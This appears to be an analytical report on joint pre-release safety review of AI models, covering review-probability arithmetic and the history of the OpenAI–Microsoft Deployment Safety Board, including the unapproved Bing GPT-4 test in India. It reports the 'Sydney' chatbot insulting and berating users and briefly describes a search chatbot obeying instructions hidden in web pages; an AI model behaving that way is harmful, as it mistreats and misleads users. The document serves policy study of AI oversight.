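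If the developer's review alone decides, the defective model gets through with probability 0.2. If the partner's review alone decides, the probability is 0.3. If both must approve, the model gets through only when both reviews miss the defect, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If either approval is enough, the model gets through unless both reviews catch the defect, which gives a probability of 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44.

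Reviewers also wrongly refuse sound models. Suppose each company does this 10 percent of the time, again independently. When both must approve, a sound model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the companies refuse 19 percent of sound models. When one approval is enough, they refuse a sound model only if both are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time.

| Decision rule | Defective model gets through | Sound model refused |
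|---|---|---|
| Developer's review decides | 0.20 | 10% |
| Partner's review decides | 0.30 | 10% |
| Both must approve | 0.06 | 19% |
| Either approval suffices | 0.44 | 1% |

Whether joint approval is worthwhile depends on how common serious defects are. If ten of 100 models are defective and the developer's review alone decides, on average two defective models get through and nine sound ones are refused. If both reviews must approve, on average 0.6 defective models get through and about 17 sound ones are refused. Adding the second review stops 1.4 more defective models but mistakenly refuses about eight more sound ones, or roughly six for each additional defective model stopped. If only one model in 100 were defective, it would mistakenly refuse about 64 more sound models for each additional defective one stopped.

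Delaying six products may be justified to keep a tool for attacking hospitals off the market, but it would be excessive just to correct a clumsy tone of voice. This is an argument for using joint approval only for the most capable models, where a mistake could do serious harm.

Companies can end up by accident with a rule that either approval suffices, though few would choose it. This happens if the developer and the partner each offer a product built on the same model and each decides only about its own. The developer may refuse to put the model in its chatbot, but if the partner approves it for a search engine, the public can use it anyway. The chance that the defect gets through is 0.2 for one company's product and 0.3 for the other's, but the chance that it reaches the public through at least one of the products is 0.44.

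A decision rule also has to bind whoever can start the release. If both companies must approve but the partner can launch from its own servers, joint approval works only if the partner waits for it. If the partner goes ahead on its own approval alone, the probability that a defective model is released rises from 0.06 to 0.3. If it goes ahead before finishing its own review, as can happen when a company treats a launch as a small trial, neither review in the calculation stops a defective model. The test in India went ahead without waiting for the joint board.

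### When one review depends on the other

The figure of 0.06 assumes that the two reviews are independent, which is hard to achieve when the companies work closely together. Under joint approval, the value of the partner's review depends on how many of the developer's missed defects it catches. The partner's overall catch rate can be a poor guide to this.

Suppose the partner's staff receive a long and favourable test report from the developer. The developer knows the model best and the launch date is close, so the partner's staff read the report, repeat a few of the tests and approve. Their catch rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2. A defective model now gets past both companies with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That is slightly better than the developer's review alone, but anybody who planned on 0.06 is accepting well over twice the risk they expected.

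Something like this happened between the two fighter pilots over Iraq. The rules required a visual identification before firing. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, called them out as Hinds, the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as friendly or hostile, and that he had expected Hinds because of the lead pilot's call. He radioed only that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot said he took this as confirmation.

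The second pilot later testified that he had been able to recognise the helicopters as Hinds. Both men were facing possible criminal charges when they gave evidence, and it is impossible to know what he saw. If his first account is right, two people nominally made the identification, but only one had tried to decide what the helicopters were.

Two reviewers can each rely on the other to catch a problem. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite, which failed to reach its proper orbit because engineers had loaded data containing a typing error into the launch rocket's computer. Several groups were responsible for testing, but none had run the software with the actual flight data. Each thought another group was doing it, so their combined chance of catching this error was close to zero.

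Two reviews can also miss the same defects even when both are done diligently. Suppose the partner does all its own work but uses the same test questions as the developer and hires the same outside experts. It still catches 70 percent of defects, but only ones that the developer also catches. The probability that a defect gets through joint approval is then 0.2, the same as without the partner. This is difficult to notice from inside because the partner's review finds plenty of faults and looks thorough. A better check is to count the serious faults that the partner found and the developer had missed.

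Other defects arise only in the finished product. Imagine a search chatbot that reads web pages to answer questions, and follows hostile instructions that somebody has hidden in a page. If the developer tests the model without the search engine attached, it can't see the defect and will approve. Only the partner's review counts, and the probability under joint approval is 0.3. (This ignores the occasions when the developer happens to refuse the model for some other reason.)

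The next table gives the probability that a defective model gets through in each of these cases, including under the other three rules.

| Decision rule | Independent reviews | Partner relies on developer | Partner catches only what developer catches | Defect only in finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's review decides | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Partner's review decides | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
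| Both must approve | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Either approval suffices | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In practice, joint approval can be worse than the better of the two reviews, though it never is in the table. Each reviewer may be less careful because the other also checks. Suppose the developer's catch rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6 because it expects the partner to check, and the partner's drops to 0.4 because the developer has already checked. A defective model then gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, compared with 0.2 if the developer had worked alone and carefully.

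One remedy would be to keep the two teams apart, but then the partner could not use knowledge of the developer's tests to focus on what they left out. If a partner with that knowledge catches 90 percent of the defects that the developer missed, the probability that a defect gets past both reviews falls to 0.02, a third of the figure for independent reviews. The companies might do best to share the list of tests at the start and withhold the developer's verdict until the partner has recorded its own. Dividing the tests between them would save more time, but it would also create a new boundary area, and somebody would have to check that the two lists together covered everything.

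Carlucci and colleagues argue that ordinary variation in daily work can also gradually erode the independence of safeguards, without any single failure. The helicopter crews and their controllers had worked that way for months without an accident. Similarly, a partner that has approved ten good models in a row on the developer's word has little reason to examine the eleventh more closely.

### What the calculation leaves out

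A single catch rate hides differences between types of defect. A review might catch nearly every insulting answer but almost no subtle help with a cyberattack, and still have an average catch rate of 0.8. That average could be falsely reassuring, because the most serious defects may be rare ones that reviewers have had little practice catching.

The calculation also assumes that a model is reviewed only once. In practice, a company whose model fails a review will usually change something and try again. If the change does not remove the defect, and each attempt has an independent 6 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is about 17 percent. The true figure would be lower if the reviewers tested again for the defect they had found. It could be higher if the developer, without meaning any harm, adjusted the model until it passed the known tests.

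Approval can also go out of date. Leplat uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes and another does not keep up. The fighters over Iraq had new jam-resistant radios, but the helicopters' older radios could not receive messages from them. Similarly, a developer may release a more capable version of a model while the partner still uses filters it designed for the old one. Both reviews could have been excellent when they were done, but the 0.06 would no longer describe what people were using.

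A small trial release may catch faults that neither review could, because thousands of ordinary users will try things that no tester thought of. This is a good reason to run one, provided that somebody reads the complaints and can stop the trial quickly. A review is still needed beforehand, since the people in the trial are exposed to whatever the reviewers missed.

Leveson objects more generally to this kind of arithmetic. She finds attempts to extend the usual risk calculations to software, management and complex human decisions disappointing, and thinks they may be a dead end. Carlucci and colleagues accept that such calculations can work for some cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard list of steps and decades of records. They reject them for loss of control over AI, where there is no agreed list of steps and no catastrophe on record from which to estimate a rate. The calculations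 here are therefore useful for comparing rules and seeing which assumption matters most, but it would be a mistake to enter a company's own guesses and treat the result as a forecast.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a company that finds a serious defect will refuse to release the model. But a reviewer may report the defect clearly and still be overruled by a colleague with a launch date to meet, so a defective model can be released even when the catch rate is high. Adding a second company helps only if its reviewers have more freedom to block a release, and they may have less if their company has already announced the product.

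## Whose approval was needed: the joint Deployment Safety Board

The DSB was supposed to approve the most capable GPT models before OpenAI or Microsoft released them. If a model was going into a Microsoft product, Microsoft also had to review the finished product. The companies have published little else about the procedure, so it is hard to tell which releases the board had to see. People at OpenAI also disagreed, in one case about what the board had approved and in another about whether a new model had to go to the board at all.

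### How the board was meant to work

Both companies described the board in their October 2023 statements for the British government's summit. Microsoft wrote that they had set up its processes in 2021, well before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. They expected future models to need a thorough safety review and did not want to wait until a government required one. Together, the statements describe a procedure roughly like this:

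1. OpenAI trains a model. The board has no part in this because it considers only deployment. OpenAI specifically excludes earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size.
2. The model reaches a capability threshold that the two companies have agreed on, which triggers a review.
3. Staff prepare what Microsoft calls artefacts, documents that record how they looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them. Where appropriate, these cover adversarial testing and evaluations by outsiders.
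4. The board reviews the model before its release. Part of the review is finding out what the model can do.
5. If Microsoft wants to use the model in a product, it then carries out a safety review of its own. This covers the finished product, including filters and other protections that the model alone does not have.

The threshold is hard to apply because people need to know roughly what a model can do before they can tell whether it has reached the threshold, and finding that out is part of the review. Someone has to make an initial estimate, presumably at OpenAI, which has the model first. If the estimate is too low, the board may never hear about a model it should have reviewed. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, since a company knows how much it has used. However, OpenAI pointed out elsewhere in its statement that better algorithms can make a model far more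 capable without a significant increase in scale.

A joint review adds less if board members from both companies rely on the same documents, because their verdicts are then not independent. Microsoft's later review is more likely to catch something new because it tests the finished product, but it can't protect people who use the same model through ChatGPT.

Microsoft says it manages this later review independently, so OpenAI seems to have no vote in it. In 2023, difficult questions could go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Microsoft was also arranging for a red team, independent of the groups that built the model or the product, to test every generative AI product it classed as high risk.

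The board reviews only deployment, so the companies can keep a powerful model on their computers for months before anyone has to ask for approval. A refusal would keep the model from the public, but staff could still use it internally and a thief could still copy the weights. OpenAI was drafting a Preparedness Framework, its own rules for managing severe risks, that would also apply during development.

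### What counts as a decision to deploy

OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold, so Microsoft needed approval for its own deployments, even though it could run the model on its own servers. The word "approves" also implies that a company has to wait for an answer. Microsoft calls the same procedure a review, a weaker term, since a reviewer may only give advice.

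These descriptions do not make clear how the board votes. If each company has a veto, both must approve. If a majority decides, the outcome may depend on which company has more seats. The companies also do not explain who sits on the board, how long an approval lasts or what happens if one of them goes ahead without approval.

In daily work, the most troublesome word is probably "deploy". The table gives arguments that staff might make about a model above the threshold.

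| Case | Why the board should approve it | Why a company might think it need not |
|---|---|---|
| Full public launch | This is plainly a deployment | No obvious reason |
| Live test on part of the public | Real users receive the model's answers | The company regards it as part of testing |
| Preview by invitation | Outsiders may use the model for real work | The company can end it quickly |
| Use by the company's own staff | Staff can misuse the model or trust a wrong answer | The company has not released anything |
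| Fine-tuning by customers | Further training can weaken the model's refusals | The board has already approved the model |
| New feature, such as web search | The feature can create risks that the model alone does not have | The weights are the same |
| Faster or cheaper version | It may behave differently from the approved version | It may be no more capable |

According to Microsoft's description, the thresholds trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably means putting the model into a product such as Bing. This could mean that each new product needs its own review, or that one review is enough if it comes before anyone outside the companies uses the model. In the second case, Microsoft could later add an approved model to Word after only its own product review. Under either interpretation, a live test on the public would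 need the board's approval if it was the model's first use outside the companies.

There is a reasonable case for treating small tests more leniently, since a full joint review of each one would make them slow and rare. Microsoft listed gradual release among its ways of managing Bing Chat's risks, so its engineers had reason to see a small release as a precaution. But the people in a small test are no safer than they would be after a full launch. A short approval process for trials, with a limit on users and a fixed end date, would address both points. It is not publicly known whether the DSB had one.

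Fine-tuning is also difficult, because it can change a model after the board has approved it. The board may have approved a model because it reliably refuses to write malicious software, and six months later the cloud partner may let customers train those refusals away. The board should review that change if its job is to approve deployments, but it has nothing new to review if its job is only to approve models.

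### How high the threshold was

OpenAI called GPT-4 the first eligible deployment, but Microsoft wrote in the same month that the companies had used the review process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if GPT-4 was the first and others soon followed. By then, OpenAI had enabled GPT-4 to interpret images and released DALL-E 3, an image generator, and the board may have reviewed one or both. The companies may also have counted differently, for example if Microsoft included different versions of GPT-4 or models that went through the process but didn't require review.

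If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 did not need the board's approval because the product ran on GPT-3.5, a less capable model than GPT-4. ChatGPT soon had many millions of users, but the threshold for approval depended on what the model could do and apparently not on how many people would use it. That makes sense for help with building a weapon, where one determined user may be enough to cause a disaster, but less sense for bad medical advice, which does more harm the more people receive it.

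The board's procedures may also have existed for a year or more before anyone had to use them on an eligible model, so staff at both companies would have had little practice recognising when they needed approval. GPT-4 was the first model that clearly required it, and Microsoft tested the model in India without waiting for the board's approval.

### What members of Congress asked

In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety reviews before release. The questions were part of a letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), that was mostly about whistleblowers and Altman's financial interests.

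Warren and Trahan asked what the DSB's capability threshold was and how the board made its decisions. They wanted a flowchart of the whole review process that showed who could veto a release and when somebody could overrule a veto. They also asked for every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety procedures, and when, if ever, OpenAI would allow this. They gave Altman two weeks to reply.

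The questions were good, but the letter went only to OpenAI and not to Microsoft. It referred to "OpenAI's safety board", and its quotation from OpenAI's description omitted the words "by either party". The request for a list of bypasses covered only OpenAI's products. Altman could have answered it truthfully without mentioning Microsoft's Bing, even though the letter cited the India test as a reason for concern. Warren and Trahan would have needed to ask Microsoft the same questions to get a full answer.

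OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. It had answered an earlier letter from five other senators that July, so it may have replied to Warren and Trahan privately. The threshold and the voting rule are apparently still secret.

### The three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on what insiders told her. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* repeats the claim from an article Hagey wrote for the newspaper. Both rely on Hagey's reporting, so they amount to one source.

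If the account is accurate, the board considered individual enhancements as well as whole models, and at least some new features needed its approval. Otherwise, Altman would have had no reason to tell the directors that those features had been approved.

We don't know whether the board refused the other two enhancements, was still considering them, or never received them. If OpenAI was holding them back until the board decided, the review was working and the only problem was that Altman had misinformed the directors. If OpenAI had already released them to users, it had also bypassed the board.

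The directors were in a weak position to notice. They were responsible for overseeing Altman, but on this occasion they heard about the DSB's decisions from him. In STAMP terms, their feedback came from the person they were supposed to control. Natasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified in 2026 that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The DSB could easily have avoided the problem by sending the directors a copy of every decision.

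Altman does not seem to have replied publicly to this claim. OpenAI's closest response was a summary, published in March 2024, of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The company hired the firm after the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or security as a cause. That finding concerns why the directors dismissed Altman and does not establish whether he gave them wrong information about the DSB.

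He may also have made an honest mistake. Someone might have told him that three enhancements were going through the board, and he might have taken this to mean they had all passed. Toner's discovery, as Hagey reports it, shows that he was wrong but doesn't show that he knew it.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

A year later, the dispute was about whether a model needed the board's approval at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The court heard her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, against Altman and the company.

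The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. Mowshowitz names it in the summary of Hagey's article and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied giving the advice.

Murati's testimony is the best evidence for what Altman told her, since she heard it herself and was under oath. She had some reason to be unfriendly, because she had left to run her own AI company. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). She would probably have left that out if she were only trying to discredit him.

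Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had included the same episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section had the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The section adds little independent evidence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, all its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about the episode.

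OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed these weaknesses when she questioned Sutskever. She asked whether he knew that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he did not. She then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that he had only second-hand knowledge. This questioning is the closest OpenAI came to a specific reply. It is a fair criticism of the memo, but it does not contradict Murati, who was describing her own conversation.

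Altman replied in general terms at the trial. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I think so", and he later called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives are a good reason to treat his side's claims carefully, but they have little bearing on whether Murati remembered the conversation correctly.

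It is less certain whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Molo claimed at the trial that Altman had released it without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this to David Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofit organisations. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's facts were correct, so his answer isn't evidence for them.

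It was arguable whether the model needed approval. It was a version of GPT-4, which the board had already reviewed, and Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thinks skipping the board would not have been crazy. But if GPT-4 was above the threshold, a model at least as capable must have been above it too, and OpenAI's description contains no exception for new versions of an approved model. Accepting longer documents could also create new risks, for example by letting the model search a large body of software for weaknesses at once.

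Whoever was right about the model, it was odd for OpenAI's lawyers to decide whether it needed the board's approval. If one company's legal department can determine that a release falls outside the joint board's scope, that company can avoid joint approval without the board voting, and Microsoft might not learn that the question had come up. It would be safer to let the board decide its own scope and to require staff to notify it of every new version, including those they think are exempt. The board could still clear a minor update in an afternoon.

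### Who approves a release at OpenAI now

OpenAI now has a review procedure that does not depend on Microsoft. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding an important feature. These criteria are much clearer than the public description of the DSB. The framework also covers smaller updates and cheaper versions if their capabilities increase unexpectedly, so somebody still has to make a first estimate of those capabilities.

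The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews reports on what a model can do and recommends whether and how to release it. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It has four members, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee can halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter described the power more mildly, as the ability to request delays until OpenAI has taken certain precautions, and declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. The difference could matter if OpenAI's management disagreed with a request.

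The committee gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both made Kolter's oversight an important part of their agreements with the company. OpenAI promised to put safety decisions ahead of financial ones. Under California's memorandum, Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the safety information it receives. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

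The committee also looks more independent of Altman than the earlier arrangements did, because he gave up his seat on it in 2024. Kolter does not have to rely on the chief executive to tell him what the for-profit board has learned, whereas Toner and the other directors apparently did with the DSB. But all four members are OpenAI directors, so the committee is still part of the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy organisation Encode and a critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about the committee but said much would depend on whether it could hire staff.

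### Whether the committee can stop a Microsoft release

The committee probably can't stop Microsoft from releasing a model it already has. California's agreement is with OpenAI, and an agreement of this kind does not normally bind another company. O'Brien also describes the committee's power as one over OpenAI's releases. Microsoft could choose to follow a committee decision. Its contract with OpenAI might also require it to, but neither company's public summaries of the contract mention such a duty.

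The committee's influence would depend on when it acted. If it found a serious danger in a new model while only OpenAI had a copy, OpenAI could refuse to hand the model over, and Microsoft would have nothing to release. Microsoft might object that the licence entitled it to the model, and the companies would then have to argue about the contract.

If Microsoft already had the weights and had built the model into Copilot, the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw the model from ChatGPT, but OpenAI could only ask Microsoft to withdraw it from Copilot. Microsoft might well agree, since it would not want to be the only company still offering a model that its developer had declared unsafe.

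A third possibility is that the committee approves a model for ChatGPT and Microsoft later gives it abilities that ChatGPT lacks, such as sending emails from a user's account. The committee might have no reason to look at the model again. Microsoft's own product review would then be the main protection.

The DSB had a wider reach than the committee, at least on paper, because it covered decisions by "either party". But it had nothing comparable to the public agreement with two attorneys general that backs the committee. OpenAI's oversight of its own releases is better documented than it was in 2022, but there is less public evidence of a body with authority over both companies.

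Other recent changes concern OpenAI alone. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to wait for independent oversight before ending what *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI's model pause. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations that evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These assessors are more independent than any committee of directors, but they can't learn how well Microsoft monitors Azure by inspecting OpenAI's monitoring.

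### Who approves a release at Microsoft now

Microsoft published its own Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. Like OpenAI's, it concentrates on a few severe dangers, in this case weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Microsoft first checks its most advanced models for signs of these capabilities and tests a model more deeply if it finds them. Senior executives, or people they appoint, then decide whether to deploy the model. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk it finds.

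This gives Microsoft a procedure for stopping a dangerous model without asking OpenAI. The procedure is better suited to models Microsoft trains than to models it receives from elsewhere, because many of the checks take place during development. With a GPT model, Microsoft would have to rely on OpenAI for the early tests or repeat them on the finished weights.

OpenAI and Microsoft therefore each have a framework with its own list of dangers and its own final decision-makers. If both frameworks apply to a Microsoft release, that release needs something close to joint approval. If each framework covers only its own company's releases, either company's approval is in effect enough for a model to reach the public. The public documents do not show which of these is closer to the truth.

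Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, argues in general terms for shared responsibility. It states that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone" and that developers, computing providers and the companies that build or run applications each see different risks and control different safeguards. This describes Microsoft's own position as a cloud partner for GPT models well.

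Microsoft recommends combining internal evaluation by AI developers, assessment by qualified outsiders and government tests, which it wants to be compulsory for the most advanced models. The paper's summary does not include a joint board of developer and cloud partner among these checks. Microsoft may think outside scrutiny would work better. A government tester has no launch date to meet, and it could apply the same standard to every company that runs the model. But a test before release would not by itself settle who must approve each later change to Bing or Copilot.

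### Whether the board still exists

The latest clear evidence that the DSB was reviewing models comes from 2023. Both companies described it as active that October, and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute suggests that at least some people at OpenAI still expected new models to go through it that autumn. Warren and Trahan described it as a current body in August 2024, but they relied on OpenAI's earlier description. Murati's 2026 testimony was about events in 2023.

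The public summaries of the 2025 and 2026 agreements do not mention the board, but neither company seems to have announced that it has closed. Both said in 2023 that it might change over time, and it may still meet privately under the same or another name.

The joint Deployment Safety Board probably could not continue in its original form. If it still approved either company's decisions, Microsoft would have a say in OpenAI's release of a new model on Amazon's cloud, which competes with Azure. OpenAI would have a say in the release of powerful models that Microsoft had trained itself and was selling in competition with GPT. Either company could delay a rival product and give safety as the reason, and the other would find it hard to prove that the real motive was commercial. These problems were much smaller in 2021, when OpenAI supplied the frontier models and Microsoft was its exclusive cloud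 provider.

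## The Bing test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had approved it. A former OpenAI employee described the test publicly in June 2024. Microsoft denied that GPT-4 was involved, then admitted it within about two months, so the main fact is no longer disputed. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew is weaker. It is also unclear whether the people who complained about Bing's chatbot that winter were talking to GPT-4 or to an older model.

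### Complaints on Microsoft's forum

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed out that the complaint came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had used anything similar.

According to Mollman (2023) in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the trouble began when Gupta compared the chatbot with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It also told Gupta, "I do not need or want your feedback," in a passage that Willison quotes. Gupta had sworn at the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, which may explain some of the hostility, but a search engine has to handle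 bad-tempered users.

Other posts in the thread describe similar behaviour. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk had bought the company, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, another user reported having access from the second week of December to the first week of January and quoted the chatbot as writing, "You are human, and I am bot."

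One user asked Microsoft to remove the chatbot or fix it completely, Semafor reported. The Microsoft representative answering questions on the forum had apparently never heard of the test. She wrote that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could confirm that the conversations were genuine. Forum users can invent conversations, and this forum has since closed, though an archived copy survives. But the thread used the chatbot's internal codename, slightly misspelled, more than two months before that name became public. So Gupta almost certainly had access to the real product, even though nobody can now verify every line.

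### Microsoft's statements in February 2023

The thread attracted no attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing and users in the United States met the same hostility. Ben Schmidt, a designer at the information mapping company Nomic, then found Gupta's post. He thought Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia.

Microsoft confirmed the testing in India. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on "earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft gave a similar statement to Al-Sibai's publication, Futurism, but said only that testing had begun "more than a year ago" and did not mention India.

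These statements gave the date the testing began, but not the model Microsoft was using by November 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Microsoft could not have been testing it in 2020. But a chat feature can keep its codename for years while engineers replace its model. Roulston's statement did not rule out GPT-4, but few readers would have guessed from it that the test had included GPT-4.

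Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Microsoft had been running Sydney in several markets for a year and had received "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. Semafor reported that he later conceded his team's analysis had missed some complaints. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's conversation when Fortune asked about it, but referred the magazine to a blog post about the new Bing.

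By the end of February 2023, the public knew that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India and that some users had complained. Nobody outside the companies was yet discussing GPT-4's part in the test or the lack of approval.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's account and Microsoft's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, raised both points in The New York Times on 4 June 2024. He helped organise a group of current and former employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in the Times article was that some colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly.

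This was fairly weak evidence by itself. Kokotajlo worked for OpenAI, not on Bing, and he was reporting what colleagues believed. Microsoft denied the claim. Platformer reported the denial and wrote that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

Accounts of Microsoft's denial differ slightly. The August 2024 letter to Sam Altman, published by Senator Warren's office, says Microsoft denied that the secret testing had occurred. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports a narrower denial, in which Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. The narrower version is more likely, because Microsoft had already acknowledged testing a chatbot in India.

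Microsoft then reversed its position, sometime between 4 June and 8 August 2024. The letter from Warren and Trahan, dated 8 August 2024, already describes both the denial and the reversal, and refers to "Microsoft's admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, wrongly places the reversal after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman on 7 April 2026. Probably The New Yorker retold the story and Madhyamam mistook the old admission for a new one.

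Microsoft's admission is the best evidence in the episode. The company had strong reasons to stand by its denial, and it could find out much more easily than Kokotajlo which model its servers had run. After the admission, the case no longer depended on what some OpenAI employees believed.

Shaw's first answer may have been an honest mistake. The Bing team could easily have given a press officer wrong information about a test from a year and a half earlier. Even so, such a mistake would suggest that Microsoft could not quickly find out which model it had given to the public.

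The reversal also makes Microsoft's October 2023 statement to the British government less reassuring. The statement named GPT-4 among the models that had been through the joint review, which could well be true of GPT-4's general release but was not true of the test in India, where members of the public received the model's answers before the review.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval.

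According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Altman did not mention the test during a board meeting, and the director Tasha McCauley (Natasha in some reports) heard about it informally afterwards. The summary also quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, describing the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

Hagey and the New Yorker reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, all interviewed insiders, so their accounts may partly come from the same former directors. But the accounts agree on the main point, which a director would likely remember.

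Madhyamam is less reliable on what OpenAI knew beforehand. It reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if Microsoft had consulted someone junior at OpenAI who did not tell the leadership. But the article gets the date of Microsoft's reversal wrong, so it is poor evidence for a claim this important.

Whether Altman did anything wrong depends on what he knew. If he had learned about the test before the meeting, he withheld information the directors needed to oversee him. If nobody had told him, his silence at the meeting was innocent, but news of the test had not reached OpenAI's chief executive or its directors. In either case, McCauley should not have had to learn about it by chance.

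### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Two witnesses with relevant experience testified on 7 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, on a team that studied the risks of AGI. She said that the model in the India test posed no great risk, and that the important thing was to have a reliable process. Her view that the danger was small carries some weight because Musk's lawyers had called her and it did not help their case.

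Campbell's argument is sound. To exempt a harmless model from review, a company must first decide that the model is harmless, which is the purpose of the review. Staff who have skipped the procedure once without consequences may also find it easier to skip it again with a more dangerous model. But her testimony doesn't establish who authorised the test or why.

The jury also watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. She said she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. She described "repeated crisis events", and the directors' concerns about Altman included lying and resistance to oversight. The India test fits this pattern if Altman knew about it, though the directors had many other complaints.

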